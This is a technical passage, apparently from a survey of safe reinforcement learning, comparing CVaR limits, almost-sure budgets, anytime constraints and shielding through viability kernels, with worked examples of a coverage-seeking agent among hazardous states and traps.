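For a single event of fixed cost, a CVaR limit d below 1 is equivalent to the chance constraint p ≤ αd. It is also equivalent to an expected-cost budget of αd, because E[C] = p. A limit of 1 or more has no effect.

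A designer who keeps the cost of 1 per step in a trap can get similar protection by setting the limit d below 1. Every episode that ends in a trap has a cost of at least 1, so the tail bound with M = 1 limits the probability of entering a trap to αd. At α = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the agent can lose the robot in at most 1% of episodes.

### Averages within the tail

A policy can satisfy a CVaR limit and still cause accidents with a large cost, if they are rare enough. Suppose an accident costs 1,000 and happens in one episode out of a thousand, and all other episodes have zero cost. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. One in a hundred of these has the accident, so CVaR is 0.001 · 1,000/0.1 = 10, which satisfies any limit of 10 or more. The zero-cost episodes in the tail lower this average, much as the zero-cost episodes overall lower the mean.

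A smaller α makes the accident visible:

| Level α | CVaR of the spread policy | CVaR of the concentrated policy | CVaR of the rare accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary average) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

CVaR reflects the full cost of the accident only if α is no larger than the accident's probability. The designer therefore needs some idea of that probability before choosing α, and a smaller α makes CVaR harder to estimate.

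### Planning with a record of accumulated cost

For a given ν, the CVaR constraint is equivalent to

E[max(C − ν, 0)] ≤ α(d − ν).

This is an expected-cost budget on the excess over ν. The excess depends on the total for the whole episode, so how much one more hazardous step adds to it depends on how many the agent has already taken. If ν = 10, a fourth hazardous step creates no excess, but an eleventh does. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish these cases, so Chow and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state.

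In a small environment, a counter of hazardous steps makes exact planning possible, as the memory bit did for chance constraints. A hazardous step has cost 0 until the counter reaches ν and cost 1 afterwards. The planner solves the convex occupancy problem for each useful value of ν and keeps the best result. With whole-number costs and a limit of 10, the useful values are the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10. At ν = 0, the condition limits the average cost to 1. At ν = 10, it forbids any episode with a cost above 10. Every policy that meets the CVaR limit satisfies at least one of these eleven conditions, and the spread policy satisfies only the one at ν = 10.

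The separate problems are convex, but the set of all policies that meet the limit is not. Suppose one policy costs 10 in every episode, and another costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 10 over the worst tenth of episodes. If the agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between them, 0.5% of episodes cost 100 and half cost 10. The worst tenth then costs 14.5 on average, which breaks a limit of 10. Hazan and colleagues' coverage algorithm returns such a random mixture, so checking the CVaR of each policy in the mixture would not be enough.

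### Lagrangian methods for the worst episodes

When the environment is too large to enumerate, the agent has to learn from samples. The learning algorithms described below all maximise a task reward or, equivalently, minimise a task cost, and none maximises state entropy. Several extend soft actor-critic, which rewards random actions rather than coverage of states.

Chow and colleagues insert the minimisation formula into a Lagrangian:

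L(ν, θ, λ) = J(θ) + λ · (ν + (1/α) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] − d).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J(θ) is the expected task cost and λ is the multiplier on the safety constraint. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts all three quantities:

- It lowers ν if fewer than a share α of episodes cost more than ν, and raises it if more do.
- It changes θ to reduce the task cost and the weighted excess.
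- It adjusts λ much as CEM adjusts its safety weight, but compares the limit with the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost.

The method provably converges to a locally optimal policy under assumptions that include bounded episode length and the existence of a policy that stays strictly within the limit. In an online advertising problem, the constraint kept revenue in the worst cases above a company's yearly target.

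The CVaR version discounts later costs, because current costs matter more in many financial and marketing applications. The chance-constrained version does not, because future dangers in engineering are often as important as present ones. Discounting would be a poor choice for a robot among traps, because a late fall would count for less than an early one.

### Gaussian and quantile cost critics

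Many algorithms use a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward or cost from the current state and action. Ordinary cost critics predict only the average future cost. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) describes Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), whose cost critic predicts a distribution of future cost. The same dissertation also presents CEM, but does not combine CEM's coverage objective with WCSAC's CVaR limit.

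The simpler version of WCSAC treats future cost as Gaussian. Its critic predicts a mean Q and a variance V, from which the algorithm computes

CVaR ≈ Q + k√V, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and k is about 1.755 at α = 0.1. The concentrated policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Even if both are estimated exactly, the Gaussian formula gives about 63 instead of 100. For the rare accident, the formula gives too high a value at α = 0.1 (about 56 instead of 10) and too low a value at α = 0.001 (about 107 instead of 1,000).

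The later version replaces the Gaussian with quantiles. Its critic takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the cost below which that fraction of outcomes lies. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws several values of τ between 1 − α and 1 and averages the predictions. Quantiles can represent a distribution with two peaks, although Yang notes that the smoothed training loss may bias them.

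WCSAC applies the limit to the discounted future cost from every state the agent visits, as if each were the start of an episode. It does not add the accumulated cost to the state, so an agent that has already taken ten hazardous steps gets the same estimate as one in the same state that has taken none. The constrained quantity therefore differs from the CVaR of a complete episode. Yang considers the approach valid for very long episodes or strong discounting and reports that it also works well in practice in other cases.

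Yang tested the Gaussian version in StaticEnv, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal near a fixed hazardous area. Each step in the area cost 1, and the limit was 15. The results come from 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three training runs:

| Constraint during training | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Average cost at most 15 | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
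| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 15 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on average cost reduced the mean, but the worst tenth of episodes had a far higher average cost than with no constraint. The mean was 14.3, so the worst tenth could average at most 143. It averaged 141.8, so almost all the cost fell in a tenth of the episodes. This resembles the concentrated policy, although there were only three training runs, and one bad run could explain much of it. WCSAC met its limit and reduced the costs, but they were still concentrated in the worst tenth rather than spread more evenly. Unlike a coverage-seeking agent, the robot gained nothing from the hazardous area itself.

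A toy problem shows when the Gaussian critic fails. A spy carries out 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take in each. Riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces. Total cost is roughly Gaussian, and both versions of WCSAC met the CVaR limit. In a variant, spies who had gained too little after five missions had to retire, so the cost distribution had two peaks. The quantile version still met the limit at every α tested. The Gaussian version met it for α between 0.7 and 1.0, but exceeded it by a growing margin as α fell below 0.7.

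The same difference appeared in two harder navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarButton, with α = 0.5, a limit of 25 and ten training runs. In the half of episodes with the highest costs, the Gaussian version's average cost was 38.3 in PointGoal and 63.0 in CarButton, compared with 22.6 and 20.1 for the quantile version. During training, the Gaussian version's safety weight soon settled at a low value, as it would for a policy that met the limit. Yang attributes this to the critic underestimating the cost. However, staying within the limit reduced the quantile version's return in CarButton to 0.64, compared with 21.36 for an agent without a constraint.

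### Estimates from a few bad episodes

A CVaR estimate from N sampled episodes averages only about the worst αN of them. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, it averages the ten with the highest cost. For the rare accident, most batches contain no accident and give an estimate of 0, as with a measured average. Nearly all the others contain one accident and give an estimate of 100, but no batch gives the true value of 10.

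Policy updates have the same problem. In Chow and colleagues' method, only episodes that cost more than ν affect the safety part of the update, so at α = 0.1 about nine episodes in ten provide no information on how to reduce the cost of the worst ones. *BCPPO* cites earlier work showing that the noise in such updates can grow in proportion to 1/α.

A critic can reuse old data and generalise between similar states, but its errors matter more when the tail is small. Keswani and colleagues prove that if δ is the root-mean-square error of a critic's quantiles, the error in its CVaR is at most δ/√α. This bound is 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 32δ at α = 0.001. A critic that was never trained on the rare accident and always predicts zero cost has δ = 31.6. Its CVaR is wrong by 10 at α = 0.1 and by 1,000 at α = 0.001, which is the maximum the theorem allows.

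One response to the theorem is to tighten the limit by δ/√α, but computing δ requires the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues use the original limit in their experiments and argue that the error is small because the critic's training loss becomes small. That loss covers only the data the agent has collected, so it doesn't account for accidents missing from that data.

### Optimistic exploration under a CVaR limit

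A CVaR limit can also make an agent too cautious to find a good safe policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a grid world called GuardedMaze. The agent can take a long path to the goal that always costs 4, or a short path that costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. It cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. The CVaR limit is 5 and α is 0.05.

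If the guard is present in 10% of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average, less than the long one. But the short path's CVaR is 20, because the worst 5% of episodes all include the guard, so the long path is the right choice under the CVaR limit. An agent with an average-cost limit took the short path in every training run. WCSAC often took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to its critic overestimating the cost of the long path.

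Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), adds a separate policy for collecting data. It trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty about an action. For exploration, it uses optimistic estimates, which are above the critics' average for reward and below it for the CVaR of cost. It then shifts the agent's actions a limited distance towards higher reward and lower cost under these estimates. The weight on cost falls when the optimistic CVaR is under the limit and rises when it is over. The shift shrinks to zero during training.

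In ten runs for each setting, ORAC found the long path more often than WCSAC:

| Probability of a guard | Runs in which WCSAC found the long path | Runs in which ORAC found it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

The benefits were smaller in two robot navigation tasks with a limit of 10. In PointGoal1 with α = 0.5, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 with a CVaR of 8.9, and WCSAC earned 33.8 with a CVaR of 8.7. In the harder PointButton1 with the same α, ORAC met the limit with a CVaR of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it at 11.9 and earned slightly more reward. With α = 0.25, both exceeded the limit in PointButton1, at 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. ORAC's reward was 1.1 higher, but the standard deviations across runs were above 3, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

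McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent controls a building's temperature and must store electricity for random power cuts that it cannot prevent. With α = 0.05 and a limit of 720, ORAC's CVaR was 703 and WCSAC's was 700. ORAC had the better reward, −1,299 compared with −1,418, and fewer temperature violations during power cuts.

ORAC uses optimism to find reward. The effect of this optimism fades as the critics' estimates converge and the shift shrinks, unlike a state-entropy objective's pull towards rarely visited states. ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, because an optimistic cost estimate can lead the agent into high-cost states while it learns.

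### Training on one quantity and reporting another

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, by Keswani and colleagues, has a quantile cost critic like WCSAC's and trains its policy on that critic's CVaR. Unlike WCSAC, Keswani and colleagues adjust the multiplier using the CVaR of recent complete episodes, so the penalty still rises if the critic underestimates costs that the agent has incurred. "Langevin" refers to random noise that they add when training the reward critics, to keep them from settling on similar errors.

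They used α = 0.5 and a limit of 25 in ten simulated tasks, but reported the average episode cost, not its CVaR. The algorithm had the lowest average cost in seven tasks. For α = 0.5, CVaR is at most twice the average, so an average of 12.5 or less shows that the limit was met. The reported averages were below 12.5 in seven tasks. In the other three they were 12.5, 16.9 and 19.2 after rounding, so the average cost of the costlier half of episodes may or may not have met the limit.

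In a driving simulator, each collision or departure from the road cost 1 and the limit was 0.1. With α = 0.5, an algorithm could meet this limit only if at most 5% of episodes contained any such event. None of the algorithms kept even its average cost below 0.1. Keswani and colleagues blame unavoidable randomness in the traffic, although their algorithm had a lower average cost than the others.

*BCPPO* trains on average cost but reports CVaR. Its algorithm extends PPO by training five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalising actions on which they disagree. The penalty comes from Bachelier's formula for pricing financial options, but for fixed settings it reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

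Disagreement between critics does not measure variation between episodes. If five well-trained critics all correctly predicted that the concentrated policy costs 10 on average, the disagreement penalty would be close to zero, even though a tenth of episodes cost 100. *BCPPO* acknowledges that the penalty measures neither the probability of a bad episode nor randomness in the environment. The penalty also works only while the multiplier on average cost is positive, which was the case in only 0.1% of recorded updates in one of the five tasks.

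The experiments covered 175 trained policies, five for each combination of seven algorithms and five tasks. No other algorithm had both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO in any task. An alternative that trained directly on the highest-cost sampled episodes had a lower CVaR than BCPPO in three tasks, but also a lower reward.

These CVaR figures are for α = 0.05 and come from 20 test episodes per policy, so each is the cost of the policy's worst test episode. Eighteen of the 175 policies met the limit on average cost but exceeded it in that episode. If the episodes are independent, there is a 36% chance that a policy's 20 test episodes include none from its worst 5%, so some of the other policies may also have had high-cost tails that the test missed.

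## Almost-sure budgets that no episode may exceed

As α shrinks, CVaR depends on fewer and costlier episodes, and in the limit only on the costliest episode that can happen at all. An almost-sure budget Δ limits the cost of that episode directly:

P(C ≤ Δ) = 1.

In a finite environment, this means no episode with positive probability may have a total cost above Δ. An accident with a cost of 1,000 breaks a budget of 10 whether it happens in one episode out of ten or one out of a billion.

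### The remaining budget as part of the state

An agent that sees only its current state cannot use such a budget well. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) proves this with a two-step example. Suppose the budget is 10. The first step costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take a reward of 100 at a cost of 10, or decline it at no cost.

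An agent that remembers the first cost takes the prize only if the first step was free, and earns 50 on average. An agent without this memory must always decline, because accepting with any probability could bring the total cost to 20. It therefore earns nothing, and its loss grows with the value of the prize. An expected-cost budget of 10 would let the agent without memory accept half the time, but a quarter of its episodes would then cost 20.

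The solution is to add the remaining budget k to the state, so that the agent sees the pair (s, k):

1. Each episode starts with k = Δ.
2. When the agent takes action a in state s, k falls by c(s, a), and the environment moves to the next state as before.
3. An action is unavailable if it costs more than k.

Wachi and colleagues show that, for non-negative costs, a limit on an episode's total cost can be rewritten as a requirement that no step costs more than the remaining budget.

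In the environment with 100 states and Δ = 10, k takes the eleven values from 0 to 10, so there are 1,100 pairs. The spread policy doesn't need k, because its ring through all the states fixes the number of hazardous steps at ten. The policy that draws its next state at random exceeds the budget in about 42% of episodes if it has no counter. A counter lets it draw from all states until it has taken ten hazardous steps, and from the safe states after that. It then averages about 8.8 hazardous steps per episode and has a state entropy of 4.604 nats, almost the maximum of 4.605.

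### The smallest budget an action needs

To stay within its budget, an agent must account for how much budget each action could require later, as well as the cost of the next step. Otherwise, an agent with two units left might take a zero-cost step into a corridor where every way out costs three.

Castellano and colleagues calculate this for environments where each step causes either no damage or one unit of damage. The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest budget with which an agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within its limit. It satisfies

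k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)].

Here d(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage can occur between s and s′, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the maximum over next states because the worst one may occur, and the minimum over later actions because the agent can choose the best one. A policy meets the budget exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

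A planner finds k* by setting every entry to zero and applying the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. It has to start from zero because the equation has other solutions, such as k* with the same constant added to every entry.

Suppose a robot's goal is to reach a charger, where the episode ends. It can walk round an obstacle without damage or cross a ledge. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.99, but otherwise the robot falls into a ditch and takes one unit of damage. From the ditch it can climb straight out to the charger, taking one more unit of damage, or crawl onto a rocky slope and then descend to the charger, taking one unit of damage at each step.

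| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the ledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Climb out of the ditch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crawl onto the slope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Descend the slope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Crossing the ledge requires a budget of 2, although it causes only 0.02 units of damage on average if the robot climbs straight out. The required budget would be the same if the robot fell half the time or once in a million crossings, because the recursion depends only on which transitions are possible.

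This can make the limit impossible to meet. If each attempt to climb out uses one unit of the budget and fails 10% of the time, the robot needs 1.11 units on average to get out. But any number of attempts might fail in a row, so without the slope no finite budget is enough. With the slope as an alternative, crossing needs a budget of 3.

The same property makes the minimal budget easier to learn than an optimal policy. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and that every possible transition has a probability of at least μ. They prove that

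(1/μ) · ln(2 · |S|² · |A| / δ)

samples of each state-action pair are enough to discover every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The learner doesn't have to estimate the probabilities accurately. For the robot, which has four states and at most two actions in each, 716 samples per pair give 95% confidence when μ = 0.01.

If the robot fell only once in a million crossings, it would need about 7.2 million samples per pair. A designer who assumed μ = 0.01 would probably never see the fall and would compute a minimal budget of 0 for the ledge. The probability-one guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the rarest event in the environment. Collecting the samples on a real robot would also cause some of the damage the budget is supposed to prevent.

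### Sauté RL

A designer without a usable model can still show the agent its remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented" RL, uses a wrapper around the environment to add the remaining budget to the agent's observations, so it works with any ordinary learning algorithm. While the budget is not negative, the agent incurs the normal task cost, which it tries to minimise. Once the budget is negative, the wrapper replaces the task cost with a fixed penalty n at every step.

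With an infinite penalty, any positive probability of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore also solves the almost-sure problem. Sootla and colleagues prove this and show that, under mild conditions, the optimal values for finite penalties converge to the infinite-penalty value as the penalty n grows.

Despite the convergence result, the best policy for a given n can still be unsafe. Suppose a shortcut saves one unit of task cost but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the budget, which carries a total penalty of 200. The expected penalty is only 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that even a large n may give a poor approximation in some settings. A trained neural network adds its own errors, and Wachi and colleagues list Sauté RL's safety guarantee as applying after convergence.

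In practice, n cannot be as large as the theory calls for. With a double pendulum and a budget of 40, fewer episodes had unusually high safety costs as n rose from 0 to 100. Such episodes were more common again at n = 10,000 and 100,000, although the differences were small. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1. They used n = 200 in their other double-pendulum experiments.

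The same task shows how a limit on average cost can fail even when the environment is deterministic. Two established methods with such a limit, including a multiplier-based version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), produced policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely. TRPO with the Sauté wrapper had the best overall performance.

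Removing the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent's observations made it much more cautious. It left part of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The same change did little harm in a simpler pendulum task, where all episodes started from nearly the same position. The remaining budget at any given step was therefore similar across episodes, so the agent could do without observing it.

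In that simpler task, three learning algorithms with the wrapper kept every test episode within a budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but they tested each policy on 100 episodes. A policy that exceeds the budget in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of passing such a test. In robot navigation, a few test episodes exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues also tried to approximate the almost-sure limit with a CVaR constraint at α = 0.01, but it failed in a robot-arm task and left a significant number of episodes over budget elsewhere.

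The wrapper also lets a designer set a different starting budget after training. Double-pendulum policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but exceeded the budget in some episodes. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 were safer.

### Anytime constraints and the difficulty of exact planning

An almost-sure budget limits the total cost at the end of an episode with probability one. McMahan and Zhu consider anytime constraints, which require the running total to stay within the budget at every step, also with probability one. The two can differ when some costs are negative. For example, a car with a 50-litre tank may need 60 litres to reach a filling station where it can take on 30. Its net consumption of 30 litres would meet a limit of 50 on the total, but it would run out of fuel on the way. If costs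 are never negative, the two constraints are equivalent, because the running total cannot fall and so an episode that ends within its budget was within it throughout.

McMahan and Zhu work forwards from the start, listing every pair of state and running total that the agent can reach through actions that keep it within budget in every possible outcome. They then treat these pairs as the states of a larger environment and solve it with standard methods for unconstrained problems.

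There may be a huge number of running totals, which makes the problem difficult. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, with the item's value as reward and its weight as cost. If the budget is 10 and there are two items, one with weight and value 6 and the other with weight and value 5, the agent can take only one and earns at most 6. Under an expected-cost budget of 10, it could always take the first and take the second with probability 0.8, for an average reward of 10. Randomising this way makes the expected-cost problem easy to solve,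 but it doesn't help when every episode must fit the budget.

With two or more almost-sure budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the policy counts one number against either the first or the second budget. Each budget is half the total, so any policy that meets both gives an equal division.

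These results concern worst cases in which the costs are large or have many digits. If every hazardous step costs 1, a 100-step episode has at most 101 possible running totals, and exact planning takes polynomial time. More generally, McMahan and Zhu prove that exact planning takes polynomial time for a fixed number of budgets when the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

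For other costs, they round the running total down to multiples of ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The rounding errors add up to at most ε, so the resulting policy never costs more than Δ + ε, and it earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the true budget. This takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the largest cost of a single step grows at most polynomially with problem size.

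A second version lets the total cost exceed the budget by a fixed percentage. It requires the largest cost to be at most a polynomial multiple of the budget. This always holds when costs are non-negative, because the agent cannot take an action that costs more than its whole budget. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the version with a 10% excess took about two seconds for 100 steps.

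A designer who cannot accept any excess can run the same algorithm with a slightly smaller budget. The policy then stays within Δ, but its reward may be much lower. If the only reward is a prize that uses exactly 10 units of the budget, an agent whose budget is cut from 10 to 9.99 gets no reward. In the random tests, the loss was small.

A later algorithm, from *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), avoids this problem for a single constraint. It finds the lowest worst-case cost at which a policy can earn a given reward, rather than the highest reward within a given budget. It rounds rewards instead of costs, so rounding cannot break the budget. The resulting policy never exceeds the budget Δ and earns at most ε less than the best one. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards are not too large. A version for non-negative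 rewards gives up at most a chosen fraction of the best reward.

McMahan notes that no such scheme can cover chance constraints or several almost-sure budgets, because those problems are provably hard even to approximate. The polynomial bound on running time can also be very large. It grows with the seventh power of the episode length and the fifth power of the number of states, which gives a factor of 10²⁴ for 100 steps and 100 states.

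### Planning for state entropy

These algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, which state entropy is not. But the remaining budget also works with the occupancy method used for expected-cost budgets. Let qₜ(s, k, a) be the probability that at step t the agent is in state s with k units left and takes action a. The same equations as before keep these numbers consistent with the dynamics, except that k now falls by c(s, a) after each step. The budget requires only that

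qₜ(s, k, a) = 0 whenever c(s, a) > k.

The equations also exclude dead ends, because they force the probability of reaching any pair (s, k) with no available action to be zero.

The state occupancy is

ρ(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ Σₐ qₜ(s, k, a).

State entropy is concave in q, because ρ is linear in q and entropy is concave in ρ. All the constraints are linear, so the planner's problem is still convex when the model is known and the set of budget levels is finite. A random mixture of two permitted policies could break a CVaR limit, but it cannot exceed the almost-sure budget Δ, because every episode comes from a policy that stays within Δ.

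The drawback is the problem's size, which reaches 11 million unknowns with 100 states, 100 actions, 100 steps and 11 budget levels. If the costs produce too many levels, McMahan and Zhu's rounding can reduce the number, and it also works for entropy. The rounded total is never above the true one, so every policy that meets the true budget is still available, and any policy the rounding allows exceeds that budget by at most ε.

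As with the memory bit, the sum over k counts a state once, whatever budget remains. If the designer maximised the entropy of the pairs (s, k) instead, the agent would be rewarded for visiting the same room with different budgets, which adds nothing to coverage. An agent that estimates entropy from neighbouring samples should likewise leave the remaining budget out when it computes the distances between them.

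McMahan and Zhu prove that a reward maximiser under an anytime constraint never needs to choose at random, but an entropy maximiser may need to. In the 100-state environment with Δ = 1, a deterministic policy repeats the same episode every time, so it visits at most one hazardous state and its entropy is at most 4.480 nats. Randomly choosing which hazardous state to visit in each episode gives 4.534 nats.

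### What the entropy maximiser does with its budget

The value 4.534 is also the highest entropy under an expected-cost budget of 1. In this environment, the two kinds of budget give the same maximum whenever the budget Δ is a whole number, because the agent can take exactly Δ hazardous steps in each episode and vary which states it visits. With Δ = 10, the spread policy meets the budget, so the designer can forbid the concentrated policy without losing any entropy.

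The agent loses coverage when it cannot spread a cost across episodes. In the building with a hazardous doorway, an expected-cost budget of 0.1 allows the agent to cross in one episode out of ten, which gives an entropy of about 4.235 nats. An almost-sure budget of 0.1 rules out crossing in any episode, so the entropy is at most 3.912 nats.

A positive budget resets at the start of each episode, so the agent can keep entering hazards. Under Δ = 10, an agent with perfect coverage takes exactly ten hazardous steps per episode, or 10,000 over 1,000 episodes, as it would under a CVaR limit of 10.

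The size of the budget also determines whether a Sauté-style penalty can work. Suppose the designer subtracts from the entropy objective a fixed penalty times the share of episodes that overspend. At Δ = 1, replacing permitted episodes with ones spent entirely among hazards gains less than 2.4 nats per unit of that share, so a penalty of 2.4 is enough to prevent overspending. At Δ = 0, no finite penalty is enough to keep an entropy maximiser out of the hazards completely.

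With traps, Δ = 10 also has the same effect as a CVaR limit of 10. It forbids the early-entry policy, but an agent must end every episode in a trap to achieve perfect coverage. Entering a trap at step t needs a budget of 101 − t, so the agent can enter one from step 91 onwards.

Discounting makes late falls count less against an almost-sure budget, as it does with an expected-cost budget. In Sauté RL's general form, the wrapper divides the remaining budget by the discount factor after each step, so an unspent budget grows. With a factor of 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to 100 after about 230 steps, which is enough to stay in a trap forever. Sootla and colleagues did not discount safety costs in their Sauté experiments. Without discounting, staying in a trap forever has infinite cost, so no finite budget allows entry.

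An almost-sure budget excludes traps from finite episodes only if it is smaller than the cost of a single entry. At a cost of 1 per step, Δ must be below 1, which also forbids any harmless contact that costs 1. The designer can instead assign a higher cost to entering a trap. Suppose five of the ten hazardous states are traps and five are hot surfaces that the agent can leave. If a step on a hot surface costs 1, entering a trap costs 11 and Δ = 10, the agent can cover the 95 states that are not traps evenly, for an entropy of ln 95 = 4.554 nats, without ever entering a trap. Any entry cost above 10 rules out traps, along with every action that has even a small chance of leading to one, whereas under an expected-cost budget a higher entry cost would only make entries rarer.

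## State-wise hard constraints on where the agent may go

A state-wise hard constraint requires the agent to stay out of the hazard set at every step with probability one. If each hazardous step costs 1, this is the same as an almost-sure budget of 0. The other constraints also become equivalent to it when their limits are zero. Because costs are never negative, an average or CVaR of zero rules out costly episodes even at a rate of one in a million.

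The terminology varies. Wachi and colleagues use "state constraint" for a bound on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an expected-cost budget. They call the hard limit discussed here an almost-sure instantaneous constraint and mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses. They note that almost-sure limits usually reduce the reward an agent can earn.

### The viability kernel

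To stay out of hazardous states, an agent often has to act several steps in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 per step and then moves forward by its new speed. At speed 3, with the cliff three cells ahead, it can brake to speed 2 and end up one cell from the cliff. It can then brake only to speed 1, which takes it over the edge. The car was therefore already certain to fall in the first state, even though that state was not itself a hazard.

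The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid the hazard set for ever with certainty. In a finite environment with a known model, a planner can compute it by deletion:

1. Delete all hazardous states.
2. Delete every action that can lead out of the remaining set with any positive probability.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

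Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the set, so the agent can stay in it forever. From any deleted state, every policy has a positive probability of reaching a hazard, so no larger set would guarantee safety. In the car example, the first round deletes the state with speed 2 and the cliff one cell ahead, and the second deletes the state with speed 3 and the cliff three cells ahead. A car at speed v is in the kernel only if the cliff is more than v(v − 1)/2 cells ahead.

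Computing the kernel takes little compute if the model is small enough to list in full. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives a computation that grows linearly with the number of states. Like Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget, the kernel depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If entering a hazard counts as one unit of damage, the kernel is the set of states whose minimal budget is 0.

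### Shields and action masks

A shield can enforce the result while the agent acts. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a post-posed shield, the kind described earlier, which replaces unsafe actions after it chooses. They compute both by solving a game in which the environment may choose any possible outcome. This gives the same permitted actions as the deletion procedure, because a guarantee with probability one has to hold for every possible outcome.

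The shield can allow every action that belongs to at least one safe strategy, so a shield with a risk threshold of zero never has to interfere with a policy that is already safe.

Safety rules can also depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. A designer can add a timer to the state, like the memory bit for chance constraints, and then run the same deletion procedure on the larger environment.

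*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that connects shields to standard training code. The library implements the preemptive design as an action mask, a list of true-or-false values marking which actions the learning algorithm may choose. For the post-posed design, the designer chooses how to replace an unsafe action, for example with a fixed braking action, the safe action with the lowest risk or the one with the highest estimated value.

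Replacing blocked moves can make coverage less even. In the environment with 100 states, suppose an agent draws its next state uniformly at random and a shield replaces every move into a hazard with a move to the same safe state. That state receives 11% of the visits and the other 89 safe states receive 1% each, for a state entropy of 4.341 nats. With an action mask, the same agent draws evenly from the 90 safe states and reaches 4.500 nats. An agent that trains with the post-posed shield can close this gap by learning not to propose the blocked moves.

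The model behind a shield can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues require this simplified model to be conservative, meaning it must include every behaviour possible in the real environment. Simplification can therefore reduce coverage. If the model merges each of the 10 hazardous states with a different safe neighbour, the shield has to block all 20 states, and the highest entropy falls to ln 80 = 4.382 nats.

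### Coverage inside the kernel

For a coverage-seeking agent, the planner can use the same occupancy method as before and remove the unknowns for deleted states and actions. The problem remains convex. The agent has no budget to track, and any random mixture of permitted policies is also permitted.

In the environment with 100 states, the kernel is the set of 90 safe states, and the permitted actions are those that lead to a state in it. The maximum state entropy falls from 4.605 to ln 90 = 4.500 nats. The constraint forbids the spread, concentrated and trap policies because each enters the hazard set in at least some episodes. Unlike any finite penalty, it keeps the agent out of the hazard set entirely, because the entropy bonus has no effect on unavailable actions.

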